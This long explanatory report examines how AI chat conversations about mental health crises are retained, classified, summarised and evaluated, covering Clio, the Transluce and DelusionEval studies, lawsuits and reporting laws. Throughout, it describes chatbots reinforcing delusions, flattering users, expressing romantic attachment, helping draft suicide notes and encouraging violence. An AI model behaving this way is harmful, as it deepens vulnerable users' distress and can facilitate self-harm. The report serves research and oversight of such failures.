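Since June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use its most capable models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, even if they otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic said some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different attempts to get past a safeguard. A user's deterioration over several weeks also becomes visible only across many requests, although Anthropic's reasons concern misuse and not mental health.

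#### The court order

In 2025 The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI obtained a court order that made the company keep consumer and API conversations indefinitely, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions, which included ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and zero-retention customers. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some data from April to September.

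That store probably contains many crisis conversations that would otherwise have been deleted. No one could use it to evaluate ChatGPT, because only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. Users learned from the order that a company's promise to delete a chat has limits, which might make some more careful about what they write.

### Who may open a conversation

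OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. The last reason could cover almost any chat, but users can opt out, and OpenAI doesn't use business accounts to improve its models by default. The company logs every access. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, which is hard for someone who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts.

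Anthropic has a narrower rule: by default, its employees can't read a consumer's conversation unless the user shares it as feedback or the company needs to review it to enforce its usage policy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) also mentions auditing the company's safety systems as a permitted purpose.

These rules are better suited to finding misuse than bad care. A person who tells Claude about suicidal thoughts has usually not broken any rule, and someone who gets a careless reply may close the app without pressing the feedback button. In that case, no one at Anthropic reads the conversation unless a classifier flags it or an audit happens to include it.

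Opt-outs can also distort a sample. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis, and that 40% of them have opted out of review, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among the users whose chats can still be reviewed, only about 0.11% would be in crisis. The company would underestimate the share of users in crisis by about a quarter, even if its reviewers made no mistakes. The Ash audit has the same weakness because it covered only users who had consented.

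### Classifiers on chats that nobody reads

Software can label a conversation without anyone reading it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without human review of the conversations.

The classifiers are prompts for a language model, and the study kept only the labels they produced. Five broad classifiers first check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on ChatGPT. If one of these is positive, the system runs related narrower classifiers, such as whether the user is seeking support or ChatGPT has called them by a pet name. Using two stages saves a lot of computing, but a conversation that the broad classifiers miss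 never reaches the narrow ones. None of the five broad categories is specifically about suicide or self-harm.

Phang and colleagues focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most of whom rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth of users for each classifier triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group.

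To check the labels, Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and compared the labels with survey answers from around 400 of the users. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. The survey comparison doesn't require anyone to read a private chat. It suggests that the labels reflect real differences between groups of users, but it can't show how many vulnerable people the classifiers missed or whether ChatGPT answered them well. The researchers treat the labels as descriptive statistics and expect some individual labels to be wrong. They also published the prompts, so others can test the classifiers on conversations they are allowed to read.

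### Summaries in place of transcripts

Classifiers find only what their designers thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, partly to find patterns nobody had anticipated.

Suppose a user talks to Claude about a divorce, then about insomnia, and near the end writes that they would rather not wake up. Clio first has a model summarise the conversation without private details, perhaps as "the user wants help coping with a separation and poor sleep". It then converts the summary into numbers that represent its meaning, groups it with similar summaries, and discards groups that are too small. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description for the group. Another check removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group.

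Every later step depends on that first summary. If it leaves out the remark about not waking up, the analyst cannot know that anyone made it. Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of 200 conversations against the originals and judged 96% of them accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful requests, so it might well have kept this remark.

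Half of the 200 conversations were sampled at random, and half came from chats that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. At the rates OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT, 100 random conversations would probably include no crises. The overall accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Clio summarises crisis conversations.

#### Clio and emotional conversations

In June 2025 Anthropic published the Clio study of support and companionship described earlier. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called it the company's first formal acknowledgement that people used Claude this way. Among the counselling conversations, Anthropic found people who may need help, working through anxiety, chronic symptoms and stress at work, but also people who were only drafting clinical documents and assessment materials.

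Grouping conversations by topic is easier than judging how a user feels. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite Clio's original accuracy figures for questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour, because the 2024 paper tested accuracy only on topics. However, the 2025 study included its own manual validation.

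The tool can also exaggerate problems. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a fault in every one. Group descriptions tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations, so a typical conversation may be milder than the group's title suggests. Anthropic concedes that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Its teams reword their questions over several weeks to deal with this.

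### What a minimum group size hides

A description of a few people's conversations might reveal who they are, so Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is therefore "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Suppose an evaluator runs the tool on 250,000 conversations, about the size of the samples Anthropic used for studies in 2026. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 0.1% of these are crisis conversations and that the chatbot offers no help in 4% of those.

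| Pattern | Conversations | Visible with a minimum of 50? | Visible with a minimum of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crisis conversations | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Suicidal ideation, help offered | 160 | Yes | No |
| Self-injury, help offered | 80 | Yes | No |
| No help offered | 10 | No | No |

With a minimum of 50, an evaluator who looks at the separate patterns sees two groups in which the chatbot offered help and no group in which it didn't. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to release, so the 10 failures might end up in a larger group, such as one called "emotional support", whose description doesn't mention them.

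A larger sample would help. About 1.25 million conversations would contain 50 of these failures on average and would cost only about $600 to process at the 2024 paper's prices, roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations. But the tool would still have to put nearly all of the failures in the same group, which it won't do if it groups conversations by what the user asked for instead of how the chatbot replied.

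The minimum number of accounts is a separate obstacle. Sixty bad conversations from 12 heavy users would meet a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 50 accounts. The slow spirals that Morrin and colleagues describe could also involve many conversations but few people.

Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers, such as whether the chatbot offered help, to measure how common something is. The minimum still applies to each answer, although a reader can sometimes find the hidden number by subtraction. If the tool reports 250 crisis conversations and help in 240 of them, an evaluator can tell that the chatbot didn't offer help in the other 10, but not how those conversations went wrong. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

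Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially after outside privacy testers linked one group of conversations to a popular open source project, though they could not identify any users. Caution is warranted because Annamalai and colleagues showed, using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats, that its layered protections can still leak personal details. But higher minimums will also hide more of the rare failures that matter most in mental health.

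Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version of Clio for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can trace back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. They used it to find spam networks, sexual content and people reselling access to Claude, and to look for groups of harmful conversations that the company's classifiers had missed. The same method could find types of crisis conversation that a risk classifier tends to miss, but the paper gives no example of this.

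### Following one person over time

Phang and colleagues attached their labels to internal user identifiers, which let them follow heavy users for up to three months. For each user and classifier, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered the classifier, and fitted a straight line to see whether that share was rising or falling. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed a rise.

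The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the rises, because they knew too little about the users' lives. Someone whose chats show more vulnerability each week may be getting worse because of the chatbot, grieving for a parent, or finally talking about something they had kept to themselves. Reading the conversations might show which. A straight line can also miss a crisis, because it will be almost flat for someone who has one terrible week in the middle of the three months and then recovers.

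Clio's research studies don't follow people over time. Each of the 2026 studies drew its own random sample, partly so that nobody could combine the samples to identify a user. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic began with a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it also removes the repeated conversations that would show whether someone was getting better or worse.

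Reading everything one person wrote would give a fuller picture, but it would take a long time. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need nearly 70 hours to read Allan Brooks's million words of transcripts once. Most users write far less, but reading transcripts that long from just 300 people would take about ten years of full-time work. Some of what reviewers read would also be distressing, which Tamkin and colleagues give as one reason to avoid human review where possible.

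The safety summaries that OpenAI carries from one chat to another are a compromise between keeping everything and forgetting everything. Users can't avoid them by turning off memory or choosing an unpersonalised temporary chat, because neither disables the safety features that use such context. This may protect someone who opens a new chat because they were urged to get help in the last one, but it may also feel like a breach of trust to someone who chose a temporary chat to leave earlier conversations behind.

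### Confidentiality and intervention

One argument for leaving conversations unread is that some people would probably say less, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, if they expected an employee to read their chats. Most of the young chatbot users in RAND's survey had told nobody about their use, and Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist. Neither example shows how large the effect would be, since people also confide in chatbots because they are free, always available and unlikely to respond with shock.

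Users also hold back because they fear what someone reading their chats might do. In August 2025 OpenAI explained that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, in order to respect users' privacy. This choice is defensible because many alarms are false. Sending police to everyone whose messages were flagged would frighten many people who were in no danger and discourage others from mentioning suicide to a chatbot.

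OpenAI's later Trusted Contact feature is milder, since it alerts only a person the user chose. It doesn't protect someone who has nobody to name or doesn't want anyone to know.

Companies have reason to read more conversations because labels and summaries can miss what went wrong. A classifier might record that the user mentioned suicide and that the chatbot provided a helpline. A clinician reading the same exchange might notice that the number was for another country, or that the user had already called it and nobody had answered. The conversations of Brooks and Rottenberg became public through Brooks himself and Rottenberg's family. A company that relies on people to come forward will learn mainly about cases where somebody kept the transcript and was willing to share it.

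A company could review chats without intervening in them. It could ask users for permission, remove names and other identifying details, and have clinicians read a random sample that includes chats no classifier had flagged. This would give a much better idea of how often the chatbot fails, though only among people who agreed. But a clinician who read a chat from someone planning suicide that night would have no way to identify them. If the company kept a link to the account so it could help, users would have to trust it not to use that link for anything else.

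## What outside researchers can obtain

Outside researchers can't draw a random sample of live ChatGPT or Claude conversations. They depend on what companies agree to share or must report by law, what users donate, and what families and lawyers make public.

Public collections of chats are the easiest data to get. McBain, Zhang and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. About 1,300 of the conversations in the study met its strict definition of a mental health conversation. Probably few of these involve a crisis, since someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family is unlikely to agree to publish them.

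### Access by agreement

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published what it called the most expansive independent evaluation so far of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed agreements to cooperate with it.

Transluce simulated 157 users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. These simulated users talked with 77 model variants that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations (roughly 650 per variant) and over a million messages (roughly 20 per conversation).

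Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Clinicians have a good understanding of how half of these behaviours affect a person in crisis. The effects of the others, such as helping with creative writing about suicide, are less clear, so a high score for one of them isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

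The agreements gave Transluce information about real users, which outside testers usually lack. According to Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but no conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real people. The agreements also gave it special access to compare the companies' consumer apps with the APIs that most outsiders test.

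#### What Transluce found

Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The worst of the newest models therefore reinforced delusions or mania about half as often as the best of those three older ones. Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But even among the newest models, the worst did so about 18 times as often as the best.

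These percentages are not rates for real users, because Transluce deliberately chose hard cases. Almost no replies facilitated suicide, but that doesn't rule out rare failures. If all of a variant's roughly 650 conversations had been about suicide and none had gone wrong, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on the failure rate at almost 0.5%. The true upper bound is higher, because only some of the conversations were about suicide and the same 157 users appear repeatedly.

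Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios reports that replies increasingly combined help and harm, for example by urging the user to seek support and then supplying the text they had asked for. A rubric that checks only for mention of a crisis line would pass such a reply.

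Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, came across a real case during the research when a friend showed her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

#### Apps compared with the API

Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners showing crisis resources. Many tests use only an API, so they miss these banners, but their other results probably carry over reasonably well to the apps.

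Transluce couldn't test GPT-4o and other older models in the apps because the companies no longer offered them there. People have linked those models to several deaths and cases of psychosis, and the models may have behaved differently with the apps' instructions and safeguards. The test conversations averaged 20 messages, which is also too short to show what happens when an app draws on months of earlier chats.

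#### The data and the terms

SimMH-Chat, one of two datasets Transluce published, contains all the simulated transcripts, more than a million judging results, the rubrics, and the descriptions of the simulated users. Other researchers can therefore check the judging themselves, which they can't do with K-Bench.

The other dataset, MHUsage, describes how real people chat with ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form meant to protect their privacy. Testers could use it to reweight their results towards the mix of conversations real users have.

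MHUsage can't replace transcripts, though. The companies did the scanning, so any mental health conversation their tools missed would be absent from the patterns, and outsiders can't reread the originals to find such mistakes. The dataset describes how people use the chatbots, so it probably can't show how often the chatbots failed them.

Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies. It included a disclosure, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, of how the working conditions might have affected its independence, access and transparency. Such terms matter because an evaluator who needs a company's permission for next year's study has a reason to judge it leniently this year. Publishing them lets readers judge how strong that pressure might be, though it doesn't remove it.

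### Transcripts from people who were harmed

Researchers can also ask users for their chats. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 18 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to build a test. The Stanford-led team's funders included OpenAI and Google.

The logs come from the collection used in the team's earlier study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers invited volunteers through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Journalists referred some of the participants, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by AI.

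#### How DelusionEval works

The researchers cut the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 different ones in which the original chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours. The behaviours include endorsing a delusion, telling the user that their ideas have grand significance, expressing romantic feelings and facilitating self-harm. Two of the 16, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are desirable.

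The model under test then reads an excerpt ending with one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers discard that reply and return to the original transcript for the user's next message. Suppose a man told ChatGPT that he had discovered a new law of physics, ChatGPT called him a genius, and he then asked whom to inform. The model under test first replies to the claim about physics. Even if that reply is sceptical, the conversation still contains ChatGPT's praise instead when the model answers the question about whom to inform.

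A GPT-5.1 judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. The percentages below are the shares of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Replies from | Delusional | Sycophantic | Romantic or friendly attachment | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
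| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better when the researchers tested it again, mainly because they had picked excerpts for their bad replies. A second attempt by the same model will often be less bad. A fair measure of progress therefore compares GPT-5.4 with the new GPT-4o replies. Delusional replies fell by 82% relative to the original replies and by 69% relative to the new ones, which is still a large improvement.

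Moore and colleagues suggest that the original app may also have made GPT-4o worse, for example through its memory of earlier chats. This doesn't contradict Transluce's finding about apps, because Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API.

Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning, wrote delusional replies about 70% of the time. The small model Qwen3.5-9B would have ranked among the best on a test that counted only bad behaviour, because it had some of the lowest rates of delusional and sycophantic replies. But it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

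These rates are per reply, so they can't be compared directly with Transluce's, which are shares of whole conversations. If 15.6% of a model's replies were delusional, and each reply were independent, 82% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one delusional reply.

The judge also adds some uncertainty. The paper reports 77.9% agreement between the judge and human raters, with a kappa of 0.566. The earlier study reported the same two figures for a Gemini model, so they may not apply to GPT-5.1.

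#### Longer conversations and privacy

DelusionEval offers unusually direct evidence that long conversations make chatbots less safe. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before an excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise could come from chatbots imitating bad replies already in the transcript. After the researchers adjusted for this, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points.

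The team can't share those longer conversations, even though they best show how a spiral develops. Software removed names and other identifying details from the excerpts, and eight researchers then read them and fixed what it had missed. They could do this for 20 messages at a time but not for hundreds.

It's less clear whether other researchers can get the short excerpts. Moore and colleagues write in one part of the paper that they release their code but not their data, but elsewhere they describe anonymised excerpts available under a data use agreement.

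Anonymising can also affect the results. The software sometimes replaced a name with an invented full name and a professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat and might lead a model to treat the conversation as a test.

#### Why volunteers can't give a rate

The people in the Stanford collection had to realise that something had gone wrong, still have their logs, hear about the study and be willing to share very private conversations. People who still believe the delusion won't volunteer as someone harmed by it, and neither will people who are too ill or ashamed. People who have died can take part only through their families.

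The researchers also left out logs that weren't in English or that showed no sign of delusions. All 19 logs in the earlier study had to contain delusions, so the study can't be used to estimate how many heavy users develop them. Only four participants gave their age or sex.

Larger collections have the same problem. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that the Human Line Project has gathered almost 450 stories of delusional spirals from 31 countries. We can't estimate how common spirals are from these stories without knowing what share of affected people contacted the project. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users. If everyone affected made contact, there would be about one case for every two million weekly users. If only one in a thousand did, there would be 450,000 cases, or about one for every 2,000 weekly users.

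Etienne Brisson, who founded the project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, says that only about 5% of these cases began with someone looking for therapy. That figure could be misleading too, since people who started with practical tasks may be more surprised by what happened and so more likely to report it. Still, it is a good reason not to test chatbots only with simulated users who ask for emotional support.

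Donated logs would be more useful with a comparison group, which the Stanford collection lacks. Suppose a chatbot claimed to be sentient in the logs of 80 out of 100 harmed users, but only 20 out of 100 similar users who came to no harm. The odds of finding the claim would be 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second, an odds ratio of 16. Researchers could calculate this ratio without knowing how common harm is, and it would suggest that the claim is a possible warning sign. It wouldn't prove that the claim caused the harm, because people who already believed the chatbot was sentient might have prompted it to say so.

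Some of the numbers from the logs are also uncertain. The earlier study found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases according to the paper's text, but 33.3% according to one of its figures. Either rate would be alarming, and the logs clearly show that chatbots have encouraged violence, but how often they did so is much less certain, even for these users.

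### Families and courts

Some logs become public only after a death. Sophie Rottenberg's conversation with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and her mother, Laura Reiley, gave it to NPR. Reiley and her husband did not sue, so the public knows about the log only because Rottenberg had not deleted it and her family chose to share it.

NPR describes much of Rottenberg's ChatGPT history as ordinary, such as requests for recipes, help with a CV and names for a puppy. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry. When she told it about suicidal thoughts, it replied warmly, urged her to seek professional help and gave her the 988 crisis line number, a response that would count as a success under many rubrics.

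Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, noticed things a rubric would miss. She thought ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's requests rather than to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked first about the suicidal thoughts, and about why she didn't want to tell anyone else. ChatGPT at first refused to write a note to Rottenberg's parents, but later wrote one.

Even 1,800 pages leave important questions unanswered. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg contacted the crisis line. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter might have confided in a friend or her therapist. She may be right, but a transcript can't show what someone would have done without the chatbot.

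#### What lawsuits bring out

In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Lawsuits can produce more evidence than families can obtain themselves, because a court may order a company to hand over internal records as well as chats.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports that his parents say a chatbot guided him towards suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If this is correct, the system needed a way to act on its flags more than it needed better detection, since even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 flags.

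OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be true, because one concerns what he wrote and the other what the chatbot answered. To judge the case, a reader would need to see where those replies appeared in the conversations, what else they contained and what happened next.

Court filings rarely include full conversations. Lawyers choose the passages that help their side, so readers see a few lines out of months of chat. For example, 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* quotes a message ChatGPT sent to Austin Gordon, who later died by suicide: "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do." The line is disturbing in hindsight, but Gordon had just told the chatbot that he wanted his former partner back, and many people would find it comforting after a breakup.

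#### Possibility and frequency

A single chat log can disprove a claim that a chatbot never does something, and it can reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought of. It can't show how often the failure happens or, if the user died, whether they would have lived without the chatbot.

The size of ChatGPT's user base makes it especially hard to tell whether the chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, just as many would have used a search engine. A list of deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT is therefore not enough to show that it raises the risk.

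By the same arithmetic, a real effect could stay hidden. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 810 more or fewer people would die each year. Courts and journalists would struggle to notice either change, and they would never hear from the people it had helped.

### What the law makes companies report

Laws can reach companies that would not cooperate voluntarily, but so far they mostly require summaries.

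#### California

California's law on companion chatbots, *CA SB243*, took effect at the start of 2026. From 1 July 2027, it requires operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from the reports on its website. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a late version of the bill, the reports must include the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and its protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. They must not contain personal information about users.

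The first reports should cover 2026, and they will give outsiders a number that companies haven't had to publish before, but it is hard to interpret. The three hypothetical operators below would all report the same figure.

| Operator | Crisis conversations | Referrals in those conversations | Referrals in other conversations | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
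| B | 50,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

Operator A refers people in 95% of crisis conversations, while Operator B does so in only 19%. Operator C also reaches 95%, but four fifths of its referrals go to people who aren't in crisis. A rise in the number of referrals from one year to the next could come from more users, greater distress or a more sensitive detector.

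Legislators considered requiring more. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, operators would have had to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That version also included regular audits by an independent third party, which the final law does not require. The detection count would have let readers compare referrals with detected cases, but not with cases the detector missed. An auditor could have looked for missed cases by reading conversations that led to no referral.

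The law covers companion chatbots, which the California Senate's summary describes as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions, with several exemptions. Replika and Character.AI clearly fit. ChatGPT might, since it can remember users and some people treat it as a friend, but the Legislature's analysis contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions. If operators of general-purpose chatbots decide that the law doesn't cover them, the reports will leave out the products that most people use.

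California has since tightened its rules for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions. Shorter sessions may protect some teenagers from long conversations that worsen their distress, but outside researchers will need usage data to find out. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1119 still lists the annual reports due from July 2027.

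New York's law on AI companions lacks some of California's reporting requirements, according to Mills Rodrigo. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but those laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are trying to get wording that would exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption could also remove those products from any reports the law requires.

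#### The US Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, but not Anthropic. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

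This route could reveal whether a company measured its own failure rates and what it knew about them. But the answers go to the FTC, not to researchers, and the agency must protect trade secrets in anything it publishes. The process can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. After a similar delay, most chatbots in such a study would be several versions out of date. The focus on young people also leaves out most adults, including anyone in Rottenberg's position.

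#### The European Union

On paper, the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers the most access. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and their project must concern a systemic risk, which can include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

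A researcher could use the Act to ask how often a service's detector fired and what the chatbot did next, but only if the chatbot falls under the Act. If the Commission designated only a chatbot's search function, the company could argue that a conversation about loneliness isn't a search and so isn't covered. Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security.

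The definition of a mental health conversation would also matter. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary of the WildChat study that duties of care and safety thresholds depend on whether an interaction counts as one. McBain and colleagues used two definitions, and the resulting estimates differed by a factor of 23. If a request let the company choose the definition, the rate it reported could vary widely.

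### Proposals for fuller access

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* proposes that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The repositories would also include borderline cases, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases would supply some of the comparisons that the donated logs lack. The paper also proposes that companies publish the results of safety studies, whatever the findings.

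In a secure repository, the researcher usually runs the analysis on a computer that the data's owner controls, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers use similar arrangements for medical records. A clinician could read a random sample of chatbot conversations there and take away only counts, such as 12 poor responses in 400 crisis conversations.

A weaker option is for the company to run an outsider's test on its own logs and send back the totals. Moore and colleagues hope that organisations with more transcripts will use DelusionEval's methods in this way. Far fewer people would see private chats, but the outsider would have to trust the company's work. The outsider could check that work by having some test conversations with the chatbot from ordinary accounts beforehand, without telling the company which ones, and seeing whether the company's tools find them.

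The companies' strongest objection is privacy. OpenAI raised it when The New York Times demanded user chats. The Stanford team's experience suggests the risk is real, since software missed some identifying details and longer conversations were too hard to anonymise. People also write about partners, children and colleagues who never agreed to have their information shared. A repository that leaked even a few chats about suicide could do serious harm and might discourage others from confiding in a chatbot.

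Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts from the public than to refuse supervised access. Letting a few clinicians read chats on a locked computer, with the users' consent, poses much less risk than a public download. Privacy is an even weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many crisis conversations a company found and how many of those included no offer of help from the chatbot.

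Companies also have commercial reasons to be cautious about sharing data. Internal safety data may reveal how a product works, and a published failure rate could become evidence in a future lawsuit. A company that measures its failures carefully could also look worse than one that never checked. If regulators required every large company to report the same figures, using the same definitions, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

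## Trials and outcome studies: do users get better?

Chat logs show what a chatbot said, but to find out whether its users get better, researchers have to measure how they are doing before and after they use it and compare them with people who didn't. Several teams have now done this with chatbots built on language models. The results are modestly encouraging for depression over a few weeks but provide very little evidence about crises.

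### How researchers measure improvement

The most widely used depression scale is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Its nine questions cover the past two weeks, including how often the person has felt down, slept badly or had trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. By convention, a total of 5 to 9 means mild symptoms, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. Many studies use 10 as the cut-off for probable depression. Clinicians usually treat a change of 5 points as meaningful.

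One of the nine questions on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. It contributes at most 3 of the 27 points, so the total score can improve even when the answer to this question gets worse. Someone who starts to sleep, eat and concentrate better might go from 15 to 9 overall while their score on this question rises from 0 to 2. A trial that reports only totals would count this person as improved.

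A similar scale for anxiety, the GAD-7, runs from 0 to 21. Researchers also measure functioning, such as whether people can work, keep up with daily tasks and see friends, because someone can feel a little less sad and still be unable to leave the house.

Trials often also report the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and how to reach them. With a chatbot, users rate statements such as "I believe Ash understands what I am trying to accomplish." In human therapy, a strong alliance tends to go with better results, but it isn't itself an improvement in health, and a chatbot that flatters people might score well on it.

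An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a participant during a study, such as a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. Follow-up means measuring participants again some time after treatment ends to see whether any benefit lasts.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, a d of 0.3 is a difference of less than 2 points.

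### What a control group rules out

Suppose 200 people with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more sign up for a trial. The trial randomly assigns 100 to use a chatbot and 100 to wait. A month later, 40 of the chatbot users have improved by at least 5 points, but so have 25 of those who waited. The chatbot probably accounts for only about 15 of the 40 improvements. A developer who studied only the chatbot users would have credited the chatbot with all 40.

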